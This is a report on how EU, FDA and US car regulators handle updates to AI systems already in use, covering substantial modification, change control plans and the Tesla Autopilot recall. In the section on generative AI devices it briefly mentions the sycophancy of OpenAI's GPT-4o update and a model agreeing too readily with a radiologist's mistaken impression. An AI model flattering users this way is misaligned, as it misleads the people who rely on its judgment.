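| The vendor replaces the underlying model | Only if the vendor planned for it | Significantly different accuracy | Substantial unless planned |

In the promotions case, the retailer's HR department also gives the tool performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a function that analyses videos of candidates. The new data and the video function could each affect compliance. But the change of purpose would probably be enough on its own for the tool to count as a new product, because Annex III lists promotion decisions separately from recruitment. Because the retailer made the change, it would also take on the provider's duties for the modified tool.

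If the retailer uses the tool to hire accountants and managers as well as shop assistants, whether the tool's purpose has changed depends on how that purpose is described. It has changed if the purpose was "ranking candidates for entry-level retail jobs", but not if it was "recruitment". Schnurr finds no clear threshold for an expansion within a single listed use. The narrower description seems better, because Article 3(23) refers to the purpose for which the provider assessed the system, and this vendor never tested whether its competency profile could identify a good accountant.

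Retraining is the most routine of the five changes. The new data are the same kind as the old, but the tool's performance may shift slightly across demographic groups. If the vendor's assessment provided for regular retraining, the update is not a substantial modification. Otherwise, someone has to decide whether a slight shift "affects" compliance.

The scoring weights are difficult for a different reason, because adjusting them changes neither the code nor the training data. The vendor built the interface, so it clearly expected customers to adjust the settings, but it may not have tested every combination. For example, a retailer might give so much weight to unbroken employment that parents returning to work rarely reach the shortlist. A vendor could avoid much of this uncertainty by testing a range of settings and blocking any outside it.

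When a vendor replaces the underlying model, whether the update counts as a new product depends almost entirely on what the vendor wrote in its first assessment. The vendor may have little choice but to switch models once a host retires the old version, and if the vendor uses an alias, the host may replace the model before the vendor has assessed the change.

Schnurr wants the Commission to settle more of these cases in advance through its guidelines. They would set out general criteria, such as new functions that bring new risks, and group changes by whether they occur in the model, the rest of the system, the safeguards, or the organisation that oversees it. They would also list examples of changes that do and do not qualify, as guidance for medical devices already does. Such lists would help a small vendor without a legal department, but they would quickly become outdated, and Schnurr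 accepts that companies would still have to judge many cases individually.

### Small changes that add up

A provider that judges each update separately can miss a large change made in small steps. Suppose a vendor retrains a hiring tool every three months and would consider it serious if the share of older applicants the tool shortlists fell by three percentage points. If each update lowers the share by one point, every update passes when the vendor compares it with the previous version, but after two years the share has fallen by eight points.

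It is unclear whether Article 3(23) already covers the combined effect of successive updates. The definition takes the initial conformity assessment as its reference point, so a market surveillance authority could argue that the vendor should add up all changes made since then. However, the definition refers to "a change", in the singular, and a vendor will naturally consider each update separately.

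Schnurr recommends that routine changes should generally not count as substantial modifications, because providers might otherwise avoid improving their systems for fear of a new assessment. The concern is reasonable, though CERRE's corporate members would be expected to share it. Schnurr also suggests that the Commission's AI Office, which is preparing the guidelines, could consider a periodic review of whether a series of small updates has together become a substantial modification. Without that review, the permissive approach would leave a large gap.

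Schnurr mentions that the review would have costs but does not estimate them. The vendor would have to keep the originally assessed version, or at least its detailed test results. It would need to test the old and new versions on the same applications, because comparing last year's applicants with this year's would mix changes in the tool with changes in the applicants. It would also need some recent applications, since a tool can perform steadily on old data and badly on new data. This seems manageable for a vendor with one product, but it would be expensive for a company with hundreds of separately configured systems.

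An annual review could leave a harmful change in place for most of a year. A review triggered when the total change passed a set limit would happen sooner, but regulators and providers would first have to agree on what to measure.

### Broad first assessments

Providers can also reduce the number of substantial modifications by planning for more changes at the start. Schnurr describes this as a strategic choice, since a broader initial assessment means fewer new assessments later. A vendor that documents a particular retraining method, with limits on error rates for each group, has meaningfully planned for a change. But a vendor might also claim the exemption for planned changes after writing "we will update the model from time to time", which plans for almost nothing.

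In principle, a provider that claims a wide range of purposes and changes should have to show that the system is safe across all of them, which should discourage overly broad claims. This deterrent is weaker when the provider assesses its own system, as the vendor of a hiring tool does. A market surveillance authority might examine the assessment only after something has gone wrong, and by then the vendor could have released many updates under it.

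More precise descriptions of AI systems would make it easier to tell when an update creates a new product. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, recommends that providers state the intended purpose in testable terms and use a standard form to report how well the system meets its requirements, so that results can be compared over time. "Supports recruitment" would be too vague to test, while "ranks applicants for entry-level retail jobs from their written applications" would come much closer to meeting the recommendation. Precise descriptions would give providers less flexibility, because an update is more likely to take a system beyond a narrowly stated purpose.

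Even a carefully planned change can cause problems outside the system that the provider assessed. Schnurr imagines a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward afterwards. The risk tool's vendor recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, as its plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. But the same score now means something slightly different, and the alarm system's vendor tested its system with the old scores. The alarms may get worse even though the alarm system has not changed and neither product has undergone a substantial modification.

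### General-purpose systems without a baseline

The test compares a changed system with the one that the provider assessed. A general-purpose chatbot has usually had no conformity assessment, because it isn't high-risk when it goes on sale, so there is no assessed version to compare it with. The relevant question is then whether somebody has changed its intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk.

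This is easy to answer if a company builds the chatbot into a recruiting tool that takes in CVs and returns a ranked shortlist. It is much harder if a company gives the chatbot to all its employees and some of the HR staff use it to summarise CVs, or to compare candidates' skills and degrees, before doing the ranking themselves. The summaries may influence who gets an interview, even though nobody decided to install a hiring tool. Schnurr gives a similar example from a university, where lecturers use a chatbot to write model answers and then grade students' work against them by hand.

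A low threshold could make thousands of ordinary employers providers of high-risk systems because of what a few employees do. With a high one, a company could get most of the benefit of a hiring tool without any of the duties, as long as a person makes the final ranking. Schnurr proposes deciding by how much the system contributes to the high-risk purpose. This seems right in principle, but the employer would have to find out how its staff use the chatbot, which may require monitoring that they would resent.

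The Commission's guidelines give a numerical threshold for general-purpose models, as opposed to the systems built on them. Endal and colleagues, who work in legal compliance, explain that a company counts as the provider of a modified model if the modification uses at least a third of the computing power used to train the original. This threshold is only indicative, and the underlying question is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. They object that a modification can change a model's behaviour considerably with very little computing power, and that the company making it may not know how much the original training used.

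### When is a changed system still the same system?

Ferrario argues that the AI Act implicitly answers, for high-risk AI, the old philosophical question of whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners have replaced every plank. On this reading, the conformity assessment defines what the system is, monitoring checks that it still fits that definition, and a substantial modification makes it a new system.

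Ferrario adapts a theory of artefacts by the philosophers Carrara and Vermaas. An AI system has a technical function, such as sorting patients by urgency. It also has a "trustworthiness profile", the requirements it has to meet in its setting, and a "trustworthiness level", which summarises how well it meets them at a given time. It remains the same system over time if all three stay the same.

Ferrario applies this to a tool that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak of respiratory disease that mainly affects older people, the provider retrains the tool every night for about a month, adds fairness constraints and introduces a new kind of explanation for its outputs. The hospital's engineers also make their own changes. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists it is the same system, but many clinicians disagree and some stop trusting it. On Ferrario's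 account, the clinicians are right unless the provider had planned for these changes, because the new constraints and explanations altered the requirements the system must meet.

Ferrario's account shows why stable accuracy cannot settle whether an updated system is a new product, but it is less helpful for routine updates. Taken literally, it would classify a system as new if its trustworthiness level rose by 1%. A regulator would therefore have to allow some tolerance, and choosing how much again raises the question of what counts as substantial. Summarising many requirements in one figure is also risky, because better accuracy could hide worse treatment of one group. Ferrario presents the work as a conceptual aid for auditors and does not claim to have validated a compliance procedure.

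Article 3(23) does not address whether two copies in use at the same time are the same system. In Ferrario's example, a provider has licensed a triage tool to twelve healthcare institutions. If one hospital's engineers modify their copy and it fails, do the other eleven need to worry? Ferrario finds no general test in the AI Act for whether copies are the same system. The Act mostly leaves such judgments to rules for particular sectors.

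Ferrario and Hatherley point out that many updates permitted without a new assessment, such as recalibration or a redesigned interface, still change how far users should rely on a system's outputs. A nurse may have learned over several months that a triage tool exaggerates the urgency of chest pain. If a planned update of this kind corrects the problem, a nurse who continues to discount the warnings will now make mistakes. Substantial modification would therefore be a poor threshold for deciding when to tell users about a change.

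### Testing updates on real users

Companies often try an update on some of their users before releasing it to everyone. In an A/B test, the provider gives the new version to a random selection of users, leaves the rest with the old one, and compares the results. OpenAI ran a small user trial of this general kind before the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Companies also offer private previews to selected customers and put unreleased models on public sites where visitors compare the models' answers.

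Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development from the AI Act if they take place before a system or model goes on the market or into use. The exemption does not cover "testing in real-world conditions". The Act defines this as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check conformity. Article 60 separately allows providers to test high-risk systems this way. They need a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of participants, and a market surveillance authority oversees the test.

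Schnurr explains that an A/B test on a system already on sale could be described as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system. Suppose the vendor of the hiring tool sends one application in twenty to a version with a new underlying model. If this is deployment and the change is substantial, the vendor should have completed a new conformity assessment before the test began.

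Schnurr warns that a strict reading would burden providers and could make systems less safe, because tests on real users reveal faults that laboratory tests miss. But a loose reading would let a provider put an unassessed version into use just by calling it a test. For hiring tools, the stricter reading seems better. The recruiters may have agreed to try the new version, but the applicants probably haven't, and those it wrongly rejects still lose the chance of a job.

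General-purpose models are a harder case because they have no equivalent of Article 60. If a trial falls outside the Article 2(8) exemption, the provider may face all its obligations at once, even for a preview that a few customers use for a week. Schnurr asks for guidelines but does not propose where the exemption should end.

### The timetable and the missing guidelines

No authority has yet had to apply these rules to a real hiring tool, because the high-risk requirements have not taken effect. An amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The requirements will apply to the uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

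One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially recognised, is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

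Article 96 of the AI Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification. In January 2026, the Commission promised in *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026) to issue guidance on a broad range of practical issues during the year, and its list of planned guidelines includes substantial modification. Its draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only whether a system is high-risk and leave providers' other obligations to later documents. The Commission appears not to have published guidelines on substantial modification by early December 2026. Vendors preparing for December 2027 may therefore have to decide how broad to make their first assessments before they know which later changes those assessments will cover.

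## Can a regulator approve future changes in advance?

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a medical device, it authorises only the version it reviewed. The manufacturer normally has to apply again before making a significant change. This is tolerable for a hip implant that its maker redesigns once a decade. But an imaging tool could improve every few months as its maker collects more scans. Applying again for each improvement might take longer than developing it, so the maker may decide to leave the tool as it is.

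A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) in its original application, describing future changes and the tests each must pass. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again. The EU's exemption for planned changes is similar, except that some providers, such as the vendor of a hiring tool, can assess their own plans.

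### The argument against locked algorithms

An algorithm is "locked" if it doesn't change with use, so the same input always produces the same output. Babic, Gerke, Evgeniou and Cohen argued in *Algorithms on regulatory lockdown in medicine* (*Science*, 2019) that locking is less cautious than it seems, even though it means doctors always use the version the regulator reviewed.

A locked algorithm can still drift. It can also be unstable, giving very different outputs for two patients whose data differ only slightly. Babic and colleagues therefore wanted regulators to focus less on whether an algorithm changes and more on whether it remains reliable on new data and treats similar patients alike. Regulators would have to continuously monitor how the algorithm works in practice, including how doctors use it.

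This is a good argument against relying on locked algorithms, but it doesn't show that updates are safe. A retrained model can be worse than the one it replaces, at least for some patients, and monitoring detects this only after doctors have started using the new model. A regulator that permits frequent updates still needs some assurance about each one before its release.

### The Pre-Cert pilot

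The FDA first tried relying on an assessment of the company that made the software. In 2017 it started the Software Precertification pilot, or Pre-Cert, with nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit, Samsung and Johnson & Johnson. The FDA would assess how well a company developed, tested and maintained its software in general. A company that did well could release lower-risk products after a shorter review, or without one, and would then collect data on how they performed in use.

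In 2018 three US senators, Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith, questioned whether the FDA had the legal power to precertify software companies and how it would measure a company's excellence. The FDA ended its precertification pilot in September 2022, after concluding that the approach would need new legislation. Existing law did not let the FDA excuse a product from review because its manufacturer was good, so the agency could only test the new method alongside ordinary review, and it had few suitable devices to test. As a result, the pilot never showed whether a company's general quality predicts the safety of its next update.

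An appraisal of the company doesn't limit what the company may change, whereas a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) covers only listed changes to one device.

### The three parts of a plan

The FDA proposed predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) in 2019 and authorised the first ones as early as 2020, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress gave them an explicit legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a manufacturer does not have to apply again for a change that is consistent with an approved plan. The FDA may require a plan to include performance requirements, labelling, and notification if the device does not work as intended.

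The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued that August. It recommends a plan in three parts, which the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the previous version, defines as follows:

- The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes that the manufacturer plans, and states what characteristics and performance the device should have after each one.
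- The *modification protocol* sets out, step by step, how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change. It covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures, and it fixes the pass marks beforehand.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

A plan can include updates that engineers make by hand and updates that software makes automatically. The FDA authorises a plan only if it is satisfied with the device as first sold and with each planned change. It also considers the manufacturer's quality system, and for devices in the most demanding review process, it must reject the plan if that system does not meet the legal requirements. Some of the thinking behind Pre-Cert therefore survives, but a good quality system is now a condition for making the listed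 changes and doesn't let the manufacturer make others.

The 2024 guidance also recommends that manufacturers state on the label that the device has a PCCP and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. As they make changes, they should add a description of each one and a summary of how the device now performs.

### An X-ray tool and a new scanner

Suppose a company sells software that flags collapsed lungs on adults' chest X-rays. It trained the model on images from two brands of scanner, and expects its customers to buy a third brand soon. It could write a plan along these lines:

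1. *Description of modifications:* The company will retrain the model with images from new brands of scanner. The tool will still flag only collapsed lungs in adults, and will detect at least 92% of them on every brand.
2. *Modification protocol:* The company will test each new version on images from at least three hospitals that supplied no training data. Radiologists will label these images without seeing the tool's output. The new version must reach 92% on each brand, must not raise more false alarms than a stated limit, and must not fall more than two percentage points below the originally authorised version for any age group or either sex.
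3. *Impact assessment:* The benefit is that the tool will work in more hospitals. One risk is that the model will learn to recognise the scanner instead of the disease. If emergency departments buy most of the new scanners, for example, many of the new images will show collapsed lungs, and the model may start to treat the scanner's typical image quality as a sign of illness. To reduce this risk, the company will include enough healthy patients from each brand.

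The company then makes several changes. The results below apply the rules in the 2024 guidance to this invented plan:

| Change | Does the plan cover it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on the third brand, and the new version passes every test | Yes | Release it, keep a record and update the label |
| The same retraining, but the tool detects only 85% of cases in patients over 75, down from 93% | Not with this result | Do not release it under the plan |
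| The same retraining, but the company tests it on images from a hospital that supplied training data | No, because the company did not follow the protocol | Probably needs a new application |
| The tool also flags broken ribs | No | Needs a new application |
| The tool accepts children's X-rays | No | Needs a new application |
| The company corrects a spelling mistake in a menu | No, and it doesn't need to | Keep a record |

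In the second row, the company can adjust the training and try again. But if it keeps trying until a version passes, an inadequate version may pass by luck. If an inadequate version has a one-in-ten chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes in ten independent attempts is about 65%. A good protocol would limit the number of attempts or require a final test on images the company had not used before.

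A company that released the failed version anyway would be departing from its authorised plan. The FDA says this would generally make the device "adulterated" and "misbranded", the legal terms for products that a company may not sell. The FDA could then seize the devices or seek a court order.

Section 515C also deals with one way small changes could add up. Many devices reach the US market through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device has a PCCP, the manufacturer must compare its own device with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. Otherwise it could use a version that the FDA had never directly examined. This rule does not stop the older device from getting slightly worse with each update. The X-ray company's protocol prevents this because the company compares every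 new version with the original rather than the previous one.

### Why do so few devices have a plan?

Most manufacturers have not taken up PCCPs. Of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, only 43 (5.4%) had one. Patryk Dabek and colleagues published these figures in a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum* in May 2026. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) covers the letter.

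Dabek and colleagues looked for four recommended elements in the 43 plans. They found a list of modifications in 90%, a modification protocol in 83%, a plan for notifying users in 74% and an impact assessment in 72%. About 31 plans (72%) had all four. The missing elements are surprising, because the FDA should not have authorised a plan without a protocol. The most likely explanation is that the researchers worked from FDA databases, and manufacturers can leave trade secrets out of public documents. If so, the 72% reflects only what was made public, and the plans themselves may be more complete.

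Of the plans that covered notification, 70% would notify users by updating the label or instructions, and only 33% would use a message in the device's interface. A radiologist who has used a tool for a year may not reread the instructions, so some users could easily miss a change that the manufacturer had properly announced.

Dabek and colleagues called the low use a possible "missed opportunity" and attributed it to "unidentified barriers". There are several plausible explanations, but little evidence for most of them:

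- *Inexperience.* Small or new companies might find the process too difficult. The study provides some evidence against this, because it found that the process was generally accessible to manufacturers with different levels of experience.
- *Timing.* Congress passed section 515C at the end of 2022, and the FDA did not issue final guidance until December 2024. Many manufacturers must have designed their devices and prepared their applications before then. The dates fit this explanation, which predicts that use will rise quickly from 2026.
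- *Cost.* A manufacturer has to design tests for changes that it may never make, and the FDA has to review them before the product can earn anything. This could put companies off, but the study did not measure it.
- *No need.* Some manufacturers may not plan significant changes, and smaller ones do not need a plan. Nobody appears to have checked how many of the other 751 devices have changed since.
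- *Legal risk.* Without a plan, a company that changes its mind simply files a different application. With one, a departure from the plan can make its device illegal to sell. This too is only a conjecture.

Researchers could test some of these explanations by asking manufacturers, or by counting how many devices without a plan were later resubmitted to the FDA for changes that a plan could have covered. Because an authorised plan helps patients only if it is used, it would also be useful to know how many of the 43 manufacturers have updated their devices under a plan, and whether the new versions were better.

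### When another company controls the model

The X-ray company owns its model and decides when to retrain it. But many devices that use generative AI, which produces open-ended text or images, depend on another company's foundation model (the FDA's term for a general-purpose model). The FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on 18 August 2026. The agency states on the paper's web page that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not address whether its ideas would need new legal powers.

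The FDA suggests judging a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The consultancy Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives examples from the FDA's paper. Software that suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk, but software that advises someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high-risk, even though it only provides information. Riskier devices would need stronger evidence.

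Manufacturers would gather that evidence in two stages, loosely modelled on how doctors qualify. They would first run a wide range of standard tests, including checks that the device recognises emergencies, indicates uncertainty and works equally well for different groups. They would then test it in more realistic conditions, such as a "shadow deployment", in which the device runs in a real clinic but its outputs do not affect anyone's care. The FDA would assess the finished device, not the foundation model alone.

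The first test results would also serve as a baseline, so the manufacturer could repeat the tests after an update and compare the results. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the FDA is considering a range of controls, from only requiring the manufacturer to document a change in its own quality records to requiring the FDA's authorisation first. PCCPs would be one way to handle some of the changes in between.

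Suppose the X-ray company adds a feature that drafts the radiologist's report, using a language model from a large AI developer. A PCCP has to describe specific, planned changes, but the X-ray company doesn't know what the AI developer will change next. *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), by another law firm, Hall Render, identifies this as a tension between PCCPs and generative AI. Even a company's own changes to prompts or document retrieval may be hard to specify in advance.

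In its plan, the X-ray company could promise to adopt a new version of the language model only if the drafting feature still passed all the tests. The FDA would then be approving the tests without knowing what changes they would apply to, so they would have to cover faults that nobody had yet seen. OpenAI's tests missed the sycophancy of its GPT-4o update, and a new language model might likewise pass every test of medical accuracy but agree too readily with a radiologist's mistaken first impression.

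To keep the promise, the X-ray company must also be able to test the new version before its customers receive it. It can do this with a snapshot until the host retires it, but with an alias the model may change before the company has tested it. Innolitics has proposed repeating a performance test every night to catch such changes. This should find a large fault within a day if the test measures it, but radiologists would have received some faulty drafts by then.

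The FDA therefore asks what contracts and technical controls manufacturers could use to detect and respond to updates. Hall Render advises companies to check whether their contracts cover fixed versions, notice of updates, audits and contingency plans. The notice period is especially important. If the X-ray company needs three months to test a new version but gets only one month's notice that the old one will disappear, it must either use an untested model or switch the feature off. A small manufacturer may struggle to get better terms from a developer that sells mainly to other industries.

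### Confidential master files

The X-ray company also has to explain its device to the FDA without knowing how the language model works. The discussion paper suggests a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File" to help with this. It would work as follows:

1. The AI developer sends the FDA confidential information about the model. This could include its architecture, the sources of its training data, its known failures, its results on medical tests and for different groups of patients, and its safeguards.
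2. The AI developer gives the X-ray company permission to refer to the file.
3. The X-ray company cites the file in its own application.
4. The FDA's reviewers read the file, but the X-ray company doesn't have to see it.

In Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026), the lawyer Brigid Bondoc compares this to an existing arrangement for drugs. The maker of a gel capsule may not want to reveal its recipe to the drug companies that buy the capsule, so it gives the information to the FDA instead. One file could also serve many manufacturers that use the same AI model, so they wouldn't each have to collect the same information.

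The FDA would not approve the foundation model for any medical use. The X-ray company would still have to show that its own device was safe and effective. That seems right, since only the company knows how it uses the model. But the company would be responsible for a device whose main component the FDA understood better than the company did. If the file described a tendency to confuse left and right, for example, the company might learn of it only through its own tests or questions from the FDA's reviewers.

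The comparison with a capsule also has limits, because a file on an AI model becomes outdated when the developer changes the model. The most valuable item in the file might therefore be the developer's commitment to announce updates, which the FDA includes among the possible contents. A reliable commitment would give manufacturers time to repeat their tests, and it would be more useful if the developer also promised to keep the old version running in the meantime.

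AI developers may not take part in a voluntary scheme. Innolitics reports that the FDA, in its question about the files, refers to their "limited incentive to disclose". Innolitics thinks developers could use disclosure to attract medical customers. This might persuade a developer with many such customers, but a company that earns little from medicine could reasonably decide that disclosure isn't worth the paperwork and the risk to its trade secrets. The scheme would then not help the manufacturers who most need the information.

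### Disagreements over the discussion paper

The FDA accepted comments until 19 October 2026 and received more than 500, with competing views on how to regulate these devices, according to *GenAI*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that health-care groups want technology companies to be responsible for the tools' safety and performance, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) reports that ATA Action, a telemedicine lobby group, also called for manufacturers to be accountable and supported PCCPs. However, "the maker" is ambiguous when one company makes the device and another makes the model. The discussion paper leaves responsibility for the finished device with its manufacturer.

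The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, argues in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a device's risk should depend partly on whether a qualified person reviews its output before anyone acts on it. This is sensible if the reviewer has the time and knowledge to catch mistakes. But it could also let a manufacturer provide less evidence because a doctor is supposed to check the result, which is close to what the health-care groups want to avoid. The Chamber represents both device manufacturers and foundation model developers, so it has members on both sides of any dispute about which of them is responsible for a faulty update.

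The Chamber also warns against sharp boundaries between risk categories, since manufacturers might design products to fall just below a boundary without making them safer. It wants the FDA to develop its tests with industry and standards bodies, and to judge a device by how well it does specific tasks instead of by its general "competency".

Commentators also disagree about how much a manufacturer should have to prove before sale. The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty at that stage in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a study before sale tests only one version on one group of patients, and that its cost can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Innolitics makes its money helping such companies, but its first point is fair for devices that will keep changing. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is more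 sceptical. The FDA's earlier guidance already allowed a similar exchange for other devices, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to make it. Lenz adds that the suggested controls after sale may require new legal powers.

Formal policy could take months or years. Covington notes that the FDA's main guidance on AI devices came several years after its first discussion paper in 2019, and in the meantime the agency developed its policy through decisions on individual products. If the FDA does the same for generative AI, the first manufacturers to propose a plan for changes to another company's model will have to negotiate the terms case by case.

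## How do regulators handle software updates to cars already on the road?

Many new cars download software over a mobile or Wi-Fi connection, so a manufacturer can change how a car brakes, steers or supervises its driver after selling it. American and European regulators handle these changes differently. The maker of a medical device needs the FDA's permission to sell it and, without an approved plan, to change it significantly, but American carmakers need no such permission. European carmakers need approval before sale, and again for updates that affect what the authorities approved.

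### Self-certification and recall

US carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, such as those for brakes and lights, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can check afterwards. On 3 September 2026, for example, Tesla put into commercial service a few Cybercabs, which have no conventional steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. It had told NHTSA that they met every applicable standard. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency opened an audit the same day, partly to examine how far Tesla's certification depended on its decision that some standards did not apply.

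The standards contain little about how automated driving software should behave in traffic. The Trump administration is developing such requirements, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). For now, regulators rely mainly on recalls. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA, tell the owners and fix the cars for free. If the defect is in the software, the manufacturer can often fix it remotely.

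NHTSA usually starts an investigation with a preliminary evaluation. If the problem looks serious, the agency moves to an engineering analysis, in which it gathers more data and runs its own tests. After a recall, it can also open a "recall query" to check whether the fix was adequate.

### The Standing General Order

To investigate driving software, NHTSA has to hear about crashes. Since 2021 its Standing General Order has required named companies to report certain crashes if the software was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It has stricter rules for automated driving systems, which do all the driving at least some of the time, than for driver assistance that steers and controls speed under a driver's constant supervision:

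| Result of the crash | Driver assistance | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to hospital, an inflated airbag, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away, but none of the above | No report | Report within five days |
| Only property damage, expected to exceed $1,000 | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |

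Companies must also report less expensive damage in automated vehicle crashes if the vehicle hit something or no other vehicle was involved. The five-day deadline starts when the company hears of the crash, even if it has not verified the facts. Companies can be fined $27,874 per violation per day for late or untruthful reports, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The third amendment reduced the paperwork, for example by letting companies skip monthly reports when they have nothing to report. More controversially, it stopped requiring them to report driver-assistance crashes whose only listed consequence was that the car needed towing. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* argues that the department should have strengthened the programme instead. The objection seems fair, because a car can be badly damaged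 without its airbags inflating, and NHTSA might learn something from the crash before a similar one kills somebody.

The Order deals sensibly with the problem of many parties by making each company responsible for reporting a crash or making sure that another company has reported it. It covers carmakers, suppliers of driving software and equipment, and operators of automated vehicles. One report is enough unless the companies have different information.

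NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* describes serious gaps in the crash data. A manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may learn of a crash almost immediately, while another may never hear of it unless the owner complains, so the company with better monitoring can look more dangerous. Companies also don't have to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep the software version confidential. If NHTSA agrees, it can still use the reports to compare crashes before and after an update, but outsiders can't.

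Reports filed under the Order do reach investigators. In March 2026, NHTSA moved an inquiry into how Tesla's driving software handles poor visibility to an engineering analysis. NHTSA's *EA26002 Open Resume* (2026) lists six recent incidents that may be related, all from those reports. The agency plans to examine which cars can receive Tesla's updated system for detecting poor visibility.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

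Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that combines adaptive cruise control with automatic steering. The driver has to watch the road at all times. NHTSA began investigating it in 2021, moved to an engineering analysis in June 2022, and reported the results in *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). Investigators reviewed 956 crashes and excluded 489 because the data were insufficient, the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was otherwise unrelated. Of the remaining 467 crashes, 13 were fatal, killing 14 people.

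NHTSA concluded that Autopilot made drivers too confident and did too little to keep them attentive. Although Tesla had told drivers to pay attention, NHTSA described their misuse of the system as foreseeable and its controls as inadequate.

NHTSA began discussing its concerns with Tesla in October 2023, and on 12 December Tesla filed recall 23V-838, which covered 2,031,220 vehicles. According to NHTSA's letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), the remote fix made warnings larger on two models, checked attention more strictly just after a driver switched Autopilot on and near traffic controls off the highway, and suspended Autopilot for a week for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings.

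Tesla also addressed a confusing feature of the controls. If a driver accidentally turned the wheel hard enough to override Autopilot, the automatic steering stopped but the cruise control kept the car moving, so the driver might not realise that nobody was steering. Tesla added a setting that switches both off together and slows the car noticeably. But owners of existing cars had to find the setting in a menu and turn it on, and NHTSA's testers found that drivers could change it while driving.

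Remote delivery was fast. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had delivered the fix to 1,821,966 vehicles (90%) by its first quarterly report, on 1 May 2024, and to 2,007,492 (98.8%) by January 2026. These figures don't measure how many crashes the fix prevented.

On 25 April 2024 NHTSA closed the engineering analysis and opened a recall query on the fix, announced in NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). It had already found 20 crashes in cars with the fix installed:

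| Type of crash | Original investigation | With the fix installed |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the car hit something in its path | 211 | 9 |
| The driver accidentally overrode the automatic steering | 111 | 5 |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 6 |
| Total | 467 | 20 |

The fix did not eliminate the problem, since 20 crashes happened after it, but we can't tell from the totals whether it reduced crashes. The two totals cover very different periods, so a fair comparison would use crashes per mile driven with Autopilot on. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the fix. The mix of crashes is almost the same in both columns, which would be surprising if the fix had worked well against only one type. The fix may have had no effect, or it may have reduced all three types by a similar amount. With only 20 crashes, the similar mix could also be due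 to chance.

Other evidence gave NHTSA more reason to doubt the fix. When its testers covered the camera inside the car, they found that the update had not changed when the warnings began. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of one of the new attention checks since releasing it. A new brake hose can be expected to stay in place, but a manufacturer can weaken a software fix as easily as it installed it. A recall that depends on software therefore needs a record of later changes to the fix.

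Mileage figures alone may not settle the matter either. Tesla released other updates outside the recall, including one to reduce crashes on wet roads. If those crashes became rarer, investigators would have to work out which update caused the drop. They could compare cars that received the updates at different times, but owners who install updates promptly may also be more careful drivers.

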